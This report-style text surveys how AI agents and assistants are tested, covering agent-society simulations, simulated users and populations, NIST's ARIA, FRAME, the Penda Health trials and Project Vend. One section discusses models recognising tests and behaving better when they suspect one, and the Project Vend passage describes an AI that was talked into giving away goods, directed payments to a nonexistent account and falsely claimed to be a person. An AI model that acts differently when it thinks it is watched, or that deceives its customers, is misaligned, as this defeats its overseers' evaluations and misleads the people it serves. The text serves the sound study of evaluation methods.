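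Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, try to predict when that will happen. They write the effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip, in a population of *N* agents as

*E(N) = Σ q_j(N) × Δ_j(N) + interactions*

Each *j* is a route by which information reaches a decision. *q_j* is the share of decisions it reaches, and *Δ_j* is how much it changes a decision it reaches.

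Suppose a doctor who notices an error by an AI assistant warns four colleagues. In a clinic with five doctors, the warning reaches all the others, but in a hospital group with 401 doctors it reaches only 1% of them. A warned doctor is equally careful in both places, so *Δ* is the same, but *q* falls from 100% to 1%. A pilot in the small clinic would show word of mouth containing the assistant's errors, but most of that protection would be missing in the hospital group.

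Wu and Xiao simulated a similar case with rule-based agents, in which each victim of bad behaviour told four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that relevant gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%, and its effect almost disappeared. When they replaced gossip with a public record, about 93% of decisions took the information into view and the effect survived. They found the same sort of contrast elsewhere:

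| Behaviour in the simulation | What happened as the population grew |
|---|---|
| Random pairs return each other's favours | Cooperation collapsed between 20 and 40 agents, because the same two rarely met again |
| Fixed neighbours on a grid cooperate | A stable minority cooperated at every size from 10 to 100,000 |
| Agents copy others from the whole population | They reached agreement at every size |
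| Agents copy only their neighbours on a ring | From about 30 agents, they froze into separate camps |
| Agents judge independently and pool their answers | Accuracy improved |
| Agents judge in turn, seeing earlier answers | Accuracy stopped improving at the level of about four independent judgements |

A testbed can be much smaller than the real system if it keeps the features the behaviour depends on, such as how often the same people meet and how far information travels. The pattern of connections can matter as much as the number of participants. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment with seven agents in which agents in denser networks agreed faster but were more likely to agree confidently on something false.

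In Wu and Xiao's simulations, gossip stopped working at a population size proportional to the number of agents each report reached times how long they remembered it. Two populations with different reach and memory but the same product failed at the same size, about 63 agents. The researchers' first version failed its own test, and the relationship held only after they removed a limit on memory and changed how they measured failure. They also warn that a slow process can look like a failed one if the simulation stops too early.

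In a game played by language-model agents, one scripted player refused to share. This led to ten acts of punishment among 8 agents but none among 64, despite 945 opportunities, because reports of the refusal never reached an agent that could act on them.

The method is better for choosing which sizes to test than for predicting exact thresholds. Applied to an existing model by other researchers, it underestimated the critical size by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Size can also have effects that are hard to foresee. *Novel Insights in the Levy-Levy-Solomon Agent-Based Economic Market Model* (2020) describes a classical stock market simulation in which three groups of investors ranked differently by wealth with 99 investors than with 999.

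### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) most directly tests whether single agents can represent a group. In the experiment, language models played a *naming game*. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters. The instructions did not mention a wider group or offer a reward for group-wide agreement.

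Most populations had 24 agents, all copies of one model, which chose from a list of ten letters. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each about half the time, and none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference, yet the populations mostly settled on M. To test how firmly a convention held, they also started populations in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents that always played the other.

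| Model | Populations that settled on M | Committed share needed to replace Q with M | Committed share needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 0% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 46% | 67% |

Ashery and colleagues report that all four models were biased towards M, but Claude's result is weak evidence of this, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The shares for Llama 3 are also hard to compare with the others, because they come from three runs with 48 agents and a memory of three encounters, while the other models had ten runs with 24 agents and a memory of five. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention.

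For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias to the third encounter. With either letter, an agent that matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that failed to match almost always switched to its partner's. The bias appeared in agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. As a result, M was played slightly more often, so agents playing M matched more often and kept playing it, until Q disappeared.

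A tester who checked these agents one at a time, with no history, would have judged every model neutral. The population consisted of the same models with the same instructions, so the tester would have missed the bias by leaving out the interaction. This is direct evidence that a population can have a bias that a standard test of its members does not detect.

A tester could still have found the bias in a single Llama 3.1 agent by showing it the right two encounters. But with two letters and a memory of up to five encounters, there are 1,365 possible histories, and how often each occurs depends on what the rest of the group does. A tester who stopped after one encounter might have predicted the wrong letter, because Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q at that point.

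The task limits how far this result generalizes. Choosing between two letters has no right answer and no consequences, whereas facts and policies constrain agents that schedule patients and might outweigh such a small bias. The agents also met at random, and each population contained copies of only one model. Ashery and colleagues got biased results with other wordings and with random strings in place of letters, but with F and J the split was only 24 to 16, which could easily be chance. They present the agents as AI systems in their own right, not as substitutes for people.

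Adding people could change the dynamics again. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that in a description game, groups in which 12.5% of members were AI agents reached 8% stronger consensus than all-human groups, but the effect did not rise steadily with the share of agents.

### From 24 agents to ten thousand

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, repeated the game with pairs of socially sensitive words and many population sizes. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then had simulated agents choose words using those probabilities. This made large populations practical to simulate, and the results closely matched those from live models.

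Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% at the smallest size shown to 100% at the largest. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A test with a few agents could therefore show a mild preference, or the opposite preference, where a large deployment would produce the same result every time.

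Some quantities level off as the simulated population grows. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention approached a fixed value as the population increased from 100 to 10,000. Once a testbed is large enough for this share to level off, adding more agents reveals little about this question.

Making a group larger can also prevent agreement. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses work by De Marzo, Castellano and García in which every agent saw the opinions of all the others, not just one partner's. Groups of Llama 3 agents stopped reaching consensus above about 50 members, while groups of more capable models still agreed at about 1,000. Testbed designers therefore can't safely assume that agreement will consistently rise or fall with group size.

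### Simulated customers

In the simulations above, agents deal with other agents, but developers also use language models to play the users of an AI agent. In τ-bench, one of the sixteen benchmarks in the audit described earlier, one model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to change a flight for no more than a certain amount. The agent under test sees what the customer says but not these instructions. It can look up and change records in a database and must follow the company's policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

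Simulated users make an interactive test almost as easy to repeat as a benchmark. But *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the simulated user controls when the agent receives information and, in some tests, also takes actions. An agent can fail because the simulated user forgot its instructions, or succeed because the user was unusually helpful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by putting 451 people in the customer's place. The people and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most general-purpose models playing the customer it did better, reaching 77.8% at the top, an overestimate of 14 points. (With four models trained specially to imitate users it did worse, which Zhou and colleagues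 attribute to their trouble following complicated instructions.)

The customers' behaviour suggests why the agent had an easier time with simulations. For GPT-4o as the customer, the shares of messages with certain features were:

| | GPT-4o as customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Change of approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

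Simulated customers also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, whereas a person might write only that they wanted to return something. Better models did not reliably imitate people more closely. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini about the differences and asked it to behave more like a person, some habits improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

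The comparison also raised doubts about the automatic scoring. People judged 70.6% of the tasks that the program had marked as failures to be successes. Some were probably valid solutions that the program did not recognize, or correct refusals. But people's judgements can also be wrong, because a customer can believe that a refund has gone through when the database contains the wrong amount.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulation underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and that these errors partly cancelled out in the average. They chose 18 retail tasks based on five runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. Three tasks came from each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2%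 of the time. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks may be partly an artefact of grouping tasks by the results of five runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five, which would put it in the 0% group. Chance explains the other error less well. Simulated success averaged about 68% across all retail tasks, so fresh simulated runs would probably move the 60% group up slightly, not down to 39%.

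The error also depended on whom the simulated customer represented. Agents succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across the difficulty levels, simulated success was off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates differed by almost 19 points, a gap that a company testing only with simulated customers would have missed.

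Both studies used paid participants who were also playing a part, so real customers might behave differently. Still, the errors in both studies, like those of the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, mostly made AI systems look better on average than they were with people.

### Simulated populations

A tester can check a simulated customer by giving people the same task, but a simulated city is much harder to check because there is rarely a real one that went through the same events. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews simulations that use language models in place of rule-based agents. According to the summary in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the review argues that language models worsen an old problem by making simulations even harder to understand, repeat and tie to real data. Nobody can read an agent's rules,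 its answers vary from run to run, and its cultural biases affect the result. The review's journal version, published in 2026, calls validation "the central challenge" in its title.

Realistic behavior is weak evidence that a simulation is right. Language models are trained on many descriptions of online polarization, so agents built on them may polarize by reproducing those descriptions, even if the simulated platform has none of the causes of polarization found on a real one. *OASIS* (2024), a social media simulator for up to a million agents, reproduced how information spreads and how groups polarize, but its agents followed the crowd more readily than people do.

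Simulated people also tend to be too similar to each other. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found less among simulated people than among humans. This can distort a simulation's results. Suppose 1,000 people each go to hospital when their pain reaches a personal limit, and these limits vary widely. Slightly more urgent advice from a chatbot will send a few more of them. If all 1,000 simulated people have the same limit, the same advice will send either nobody or everybody.

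The methods that make huge simulations feasible can add to this problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that not every action in OASIS involves a call to a language model. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) describes querying the model once for each combination of person type and action. With two sexes, ten age groups and five actions, 100 queries would cover a million people, but each type would contain 50,000 people on average, all with the same probability of taking each action. A larger population averages out random noise but not the model's systematic errors. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) warns that a result from one model in one language is only one of many that such a simulation might produce.

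Even the format of a message can affect the results. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, agents who read that five participants had complained about somebody showed no detectable response to the size of the population, but they did respond to the percentage when the message included it as well. One model's tendency to share with a stranger rose from about 60% to 93% over a few days, although the model's name stayed the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check how well results hold up when the set-up changes before they base scientific claims on them.

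The strongest evidence for simulated populations comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The team assembled 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States and prompted GPT-4 to answer as representative Americans would. They then predicted each treatment's effect by comparing the simulated answers between conditions. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, with predictions at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so memorised results can't fully explain this.

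This is impressive, but the task suits a language model well. Participants read a text and answered questions without interacting with each other. A correlation also measures whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, not whether the sizes are right. Predictions that were all exactly three times too large would still correlate perfectly with the real effects.

Predicting individuals is harder. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies that compared people with *digital twins*, models given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was only 0.20, and the twins were only slightly more accurate than the same model without the personal information. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so the two results are consistent. But these individual errors make it risky to use simulated people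 when the outcome depends on who reacts to whom.

### When the model recognises the test

As we saw earlier, a doctor who knows she is being recorded may check the assistant more carefully than usual. The AI model may also behave differently in a testbed if it detects that the patients, customers or records are artificial.

*EvalDetectBench* (September 2026) measures how well 12 models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Four open-source models had AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81. Given one transcript of each kind, a model with such a score would give the test transcript the higher probability of being a test about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Leading commercial models were also well above chance. Three of them, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave an average probability above 0.83 that transcripts from some of the benchmarks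 were tests. That average alone doesn't show that a model can tell the two kinds apart, since a model that called every transcript a test would have an even higher average.

These figures show whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they act differently as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), about the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes searching transcripts for signs of unprompted recognition, which would miss a model that noticed the test but didn't mention it. The study adds that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many dangerous tasks don't yet come up in real use.

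If *r* is the share of test cases that the model recognises, then

*measured failure rate = (1 − r) × failure rate when unaware + r × failure rate when aware*

Suppose a model misuses patient records in 1% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the tester will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the rate when it doesn't suspect a test. If the model fails equally often whether or not it suspects a test, the share of tests it recognises has no effect on the measured rate.

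The tester usually knows neither *r* nor the difference between the two rates. The AUROC scores can't be used as estimates of *r*, because they come from models that had been asked to look for tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. It recommends making narrower claims. For example, a tester could conclude that the model does not misuse records in settings like the test, but not that it will never do so in a clinic. A recorded failure is more reliable evidence than a clean result, though a model that thinks the test is fiction might also misbehave to play along.

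### Criteria for a multi-agent testbed

Many of these problems appear in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals on groups of AI agents that act for different people or organisations. The foundation wants testbeds that meet five criteria:

- *Scalable*: they can run a realistic number of agents with suitably varied tools and knowledge.
- *High-fidelity*: they capture how the most advanced agents behave, not a rough abstraction of it.
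- *Externally valid*: researchers can state the conditions in which conclusions from the testbed will and won't hold.
- *Safe and secure*: researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it escape.
- *Reproducible*: different researchers can compare their methods.

The foundation recognises that scalability conflicts with fidelity, because advanced models are expensive to run in large numbers, and suggests using smaller models trained to imitate them. Flint and colleagues did something similar when they replaced live models with stored probabilities. This was possible because their agents chose between only two words and had a short memory. An agent that reads email and uses a dozen tools has far too many possible histories to store in a table.

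Fidelity can also conflict with reproducibility. Companies keep changing their most advanced commercial models, as the drift from 60% to 93% in Wu and Xiao's experiment illustrates. A researcher can keep an older open model fixed indefinitely, but its behaviour may soon be a poor guide to that of newer agents. Unlike the other criteria, external validity cannot be established inside the testbed, however many agents it has or however well it runs.

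### Where simulation needs people

Simulation is most convincing when it shows how something can happen. Ashery and colleagues showed that neutral members can form a biased group. They didn't need realistic agents for this, because one clear case was enough to refute the assumption that a group of neutral members must be unbiased. To learn how often this happens in real deployments, they would have needed data from those deployments.

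Simulation is also useful for studying rare combinations of events. If a flu outbreak, a software failure and a shortage of doctors each affect a clinic on one day in 50, independently of one another, all three will fall on the same day about once in 340 years. A simulation can start on that day and repeat it a thousand times with different rules for the assistant to find which rules lead to trouble. The clinic still needs its own records to estimate how likely the combination is, because the events are not fully independent in practice. A flu outbreak also makes doctors ill.

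Comparisons between two versions of a system can be more reliable than the scores themselves, because an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. The errors don't cancel out when the simulation favours one version. Suppose version A is good at asking customers for missing details and version B is not. Simulated customers who provide everything at once don't test this skill, so the two versions will look equally good, and the company may choose B because it is cheaper.

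Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks to see whether the ranking holds. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study statistical methods that use human data to correct simulated results. In the simplest form,

*corrected result = simulated result on all tasks + average (human − simulated) on the shared tasks*

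If an agent succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated tasks, and on a random 200 of them it succeeds in 58% with simulated users and 44% with people, the corrected estimate is 60 − (58 − 44) = 46%. This correction works even if the simulation is badly biased, as long as the people and tasks in the smaller set are typical of those in real use. The simulation adds precision only if the agent tends to fail on the same tasks with simulated users as with people. Otherwise, the company would do just as well to use the 200 human results alone.

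## Field trials: AI systems tested in real or near-real use

In a field trial, people use an AI system for their own purposes or in their jobs, or in conditions close to these, whereas participants in the Oxford trial acted out written cases.

### ARIA: three tests of the same application

NIST, the US standards institute that received the 2024 testbed proposal, designed its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to compare watching a system in use with cheaper tests. Watching alone doesn't show whether a cheaper test would have given the same result. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for applications. Model testing checks claimed capabilities with scripted prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people use it as they normally would.

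Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application attempted one or more of three tasks:

- *TV Spoilers*: discuss a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information.
- *Meal Planner*: suggest meals that respect the user's diet. This stands in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
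- *Pathfinder*: help to plan a trip. Invented landmarks and impossible routes stand in for false statements that a model makes with confidence.

NIST could let members of the public attack the applications because a leaked plot twist harms nobody. But this requires another ecological assumption, that the results carry over to sensitive information. An application that withholds plot twists may still reveal a patient's records.

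*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red teaming was open to any adult resident in the United States and that 457 people enrolled in September and October 2024. Field testing was much smaller, although NIST had promised a "large number of human interactions" from it in an early overview. The scores published in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) for three of the applications draw on the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Expert annotators also judged 196 of the conversations.

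The scoring method, called the Contextual Robustness Index, converts every questionnaire answer and expert judgement to a risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. It averages the scores for each question, then combines the questions into one score for the annotators and another for the testers, using medians for field testing. The mean of those two gives the score for a testing level. (Model testing has only annotators.) Finally,

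*overall risk = the highest of the three testing levels*

The pilot report from NIST (2025) gives these results:

| Risk score (0 to 10) | Travel application | Television application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
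| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each combines a different application with a different task. Within the columns, the model test gave the lowest risk of the three levels for travel and television but by far the highest for meals. Adding a fixed amount for the effect of real users would therefore not have corrected the model tests.

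Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for the meal application's result. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The first reason is unlikely to be the main one, because the annotators also found far less wrong when people were using the application. On the five questions they answered at both levels, their average score was 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing.

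The prompts make the other two reasons plausible. There were only eight, all about one Fourth of July cookout. One asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", and several begin as if they were continuing a conversation. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so these eight prompts raised it from 3.39 to 6.30. Using the highest score prevents a serious risk from disappearing in an average, but it also allows the level with the least data to determine the result.

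The television application shows the limits of what users can judge. Its typical field tester gave it the middle mark for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. The annotators found broken rules in some of these conversations. This difference may be partly because the rules also forbid withholding harmless information, but somebody who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler. Similarly, a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug can't always tell whether the answer is wrong.

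Some of the annotators' scores are also of limited use. Their scores for superfluous information were 4.69 for all three applications in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing, so they hardly distinguish the applications. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators could not tell in 111. The scores have no margins of error, which is partly why Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications.

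NIST matched the testers' questions to the annotators' questions only after the pilot. In future it plans to match them beforehand and to add measures of uncertainty. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, which should help others to run their own. ARIA doesn't certify products, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST has also asked for comments on a more general method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which helps organisations to design tests around their own systems' risks, according to a notice from UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland.

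### FRAME: a larger panel, still mostly a plan

In March 2026, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who both worked on ARIA's evaluation plan, proposed field testing on a larger scale. Their white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. FRAME would recruit thousands of people to do realistic tasks remotely with commercial AI systems. It would record whether participants used the AI, how many steps they took, when they overrode its advice and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened, including how they reworked an answer or why they gave up on it.

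FRAME calls this setting a *testing sandbox*. It wouldn't have access to a company's private data. In a hospital sandbox, qualified nurses recruited for the test would work through invented cases in a recreated workflow. That protects patients, but the nurses wouldn't have their usual colleagues, managers or workload, so the sandbox falls between a laboratory and a real ward.

The same tasks would also go to the AI system as scripted conversations without a person. Human scorers and a language model would then score both sets of sessions with the same criteria, which gives four results. In an invented example, they might look like this:

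| Acceptable sessions out of 100 (invented figures) | Human scoring | Scoring by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted conversations | 90 | 92 |
| Conversations with people | 60 | 80 |

The system scores 30 points lower in conversations with people than in scripted ones when humans do the scoring, but only 12 points lower when the language model does. An organisation that used only automated scoring would miss more than half of the drop, even though the two methods almost agree on the scripted conversations. Checking an automated scorer on scripted conversations is therefore not enough to show that it can be trusted with real ones.

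None of this has produced published findings yet. The white paper describes infrastructure under development and leaves the exact formulas for later. Its main example is a hypothetical transport operator that wants to know which routing decisions to automate. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* also uses a hypothetical example, a rail company that plans to use AI to rank job applicants. That paper shows how FRAME would choose its measures. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and evaluators would turn the question into a definition of productivity and a list of things to observe.

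Sponsors will pay for FRAME's trials and can choose the questions, but according to the white paper, they will not control the methods or what FRAME publishes. Civitaas Insights, the company where Schwartz works, manages the forum, so it too has an interest in demand for such trials.

### Penda Health: the same model with better alerts

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends visit notes to a language model and warns the clinician about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with real patients in 15 clinics.

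Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The analysis included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The headline figure is 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The researchers randomly sampled 5,666 of these visits, and 108 doctors rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

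The paper reports the relative reduction in each type of error and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, from which the error rates can be estimated. For diagnosis, the tool avoided one error every 18.1 visits, a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. This was a 16% relative reduction, so the original error rate was about 35%.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without AI | Implied rate with AI |
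|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

So the tool helped, but the doctors still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits where clinicians had it.

#### How Penda changed the alerts

The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's staff checked 100 of its responses, rated 85 good or outstanding, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

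The second version ran in the background during every visit. A green tick meant it had found no problem, and a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could open or ignore. A red warning stayed on the screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

Much of the remaining work was on timing. Penda first ran the check when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version ran a check whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes. In early tests, acknowledging one red warning could trigger a check of the next, unfinished section, which produced another red warning. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians sometimes waited in case a warning was still coming.

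When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful. This problem had not appeared in these tests because it depended on the number of users. Penda rewrote the software so that an answer took less than three seconds on average. It also found that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even an immediate warning came too late.

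Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one section was still red. For the control group, the tool ran silently and recorded the warnings clinicians would have seen. After the first month, the share was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool than in the control group, although Penda's reviewers considered the red warnings generally sound. Clinicians with the tool were evidently reading the warnings without acting on them, or not reading them.

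From March, Penda coached its clinicians. A respected colleague in each clinic explained how to use the tool, managers discussed cases in which a warning had helped, and clinicians learned how their share of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The share of unresolved warnings then fell substantially and the tool's effect on errors grew, although the model, GPT-4o, had not changed.

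This is good evidence that the same model can be more or less useful to a clinic depending on how it is set up and supported, but it doesn't establish which change mattered most. Penda adjusted the warnings and their speed during the first month and started coaching soon afterwards, while clinicians were also gaining experience. Penda did not randomly assign any group to receive the new warnings without the coaching.

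Only clinicians with the tool received the coaching, so the main result, reductions of 16% and 13%, measures the combined effect of both. Some clinicians might have made fewer errors simply because a colleague reviewed their work every week. A trial with four groups (tool only, coaching only, both, and neither) could separate the two effects.

#### Better notes and healthier patients

The doctors who rated the visits saw only the notes. If a clinician examined a patient properly but forgot to write it down, the raters could count this as an error, and a tool that reminds clinicians to complete their notes would seem to improve care. This may be one reason history-taking improved most. It is a less convincing explanation of how the tool helped clinicians avoid giving the wrong medicines.

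The sample is also smaller than it looks, because visits to the same clinician resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this with

*effective sample = number of visits / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

where *m* is the number of visits per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With about 53 rated visits per clinician and an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, the 5,666 visits carry as much information as about 1,560 independent ones.

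Language models also scored the visits, which gives some evidence about the problem in FRAME's design. The AI group had 22% fewer treatment errors when GPT-4.1 scored the visits and 13% fewer when the doctors did, so a study that relied on automated scoring would have made the tool look considerably better.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but iAfrica reports that the deaths of two patients during the study might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

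OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. The paper came out as a preprint, before peer review. Random assignment and blinded rating make it harder for OpenAI's and Penda's interests to affect the error rates, and the paper does report the disappointing result for patients. But these methods don't prevent a sponsor from choosing a favourable place for a trial, and Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and already had a strong programme for improving care.

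A second trial of AI Consult had a different funder, the Gates Foundation, though some of Penda's staff were again among the authors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not significant. A blinded panel again preferred the AI group's notes and treatment plans, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

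The trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. A trial needs about 21,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Detecting modest effects on rarer outcomes, such as death, could take more than 100,000. The trial also began four days after the first study ended. If some clinicians in the control group had already used the tool and kept habits they learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

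Both trials therefore support the claim that AI Consult improves what clinicians write and plan, but neither shows that patients recover more often. A clinic that buys a similar tool would need to introduce it the way Penda did, since Penda's clinicians largely ignored the warnings at first.

### A shop in a simulation and a shop in an office

A small shop run by an AI can be compared with a simulated one, whereas Penda had no simulation of its clinics. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email and set prices. A formula using factors such as price, weather and day of the week determined how much customers bought.

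The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476. Every model had some runs that went wrong, often after it misunderstood a delivery date, and sometimes it never recovered. These results suggested that a good model would usually make money but occasionally fail badly.

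Anthropic and Andon Labs then put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves, and Anthropic employees were the customers. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop lost money.

Much of the trouble came from conversation with customers, which the simulation had left out. Employees messaged the AI and talked it into giving out discount codes and free goods. After a joking request for metal cubes, it stocked them and sold many at a loss. It told people to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15 online.

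Another failure was partly foreseeable from the simulation. In one simulated run, a model treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. In the office, the AI claimed for a while to be a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie. In both cases the model lost track of its situation during a long task, which a test with short questions would be unlikely to reveal.

The comparison is imperfect because the two shops used different models and the office shop ran only once. The office shop's customers also worked for an AI company and enjoyed finding out what they could make the AI do. Ordinary shoppers might have haggled less, although a shop open to the public would attract people who wanted to cheat it.

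In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the business with better tools. They had records of customers and stock, and had to check costs and delivery times before they quoted a price. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to these procedures, but it also changed the models, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

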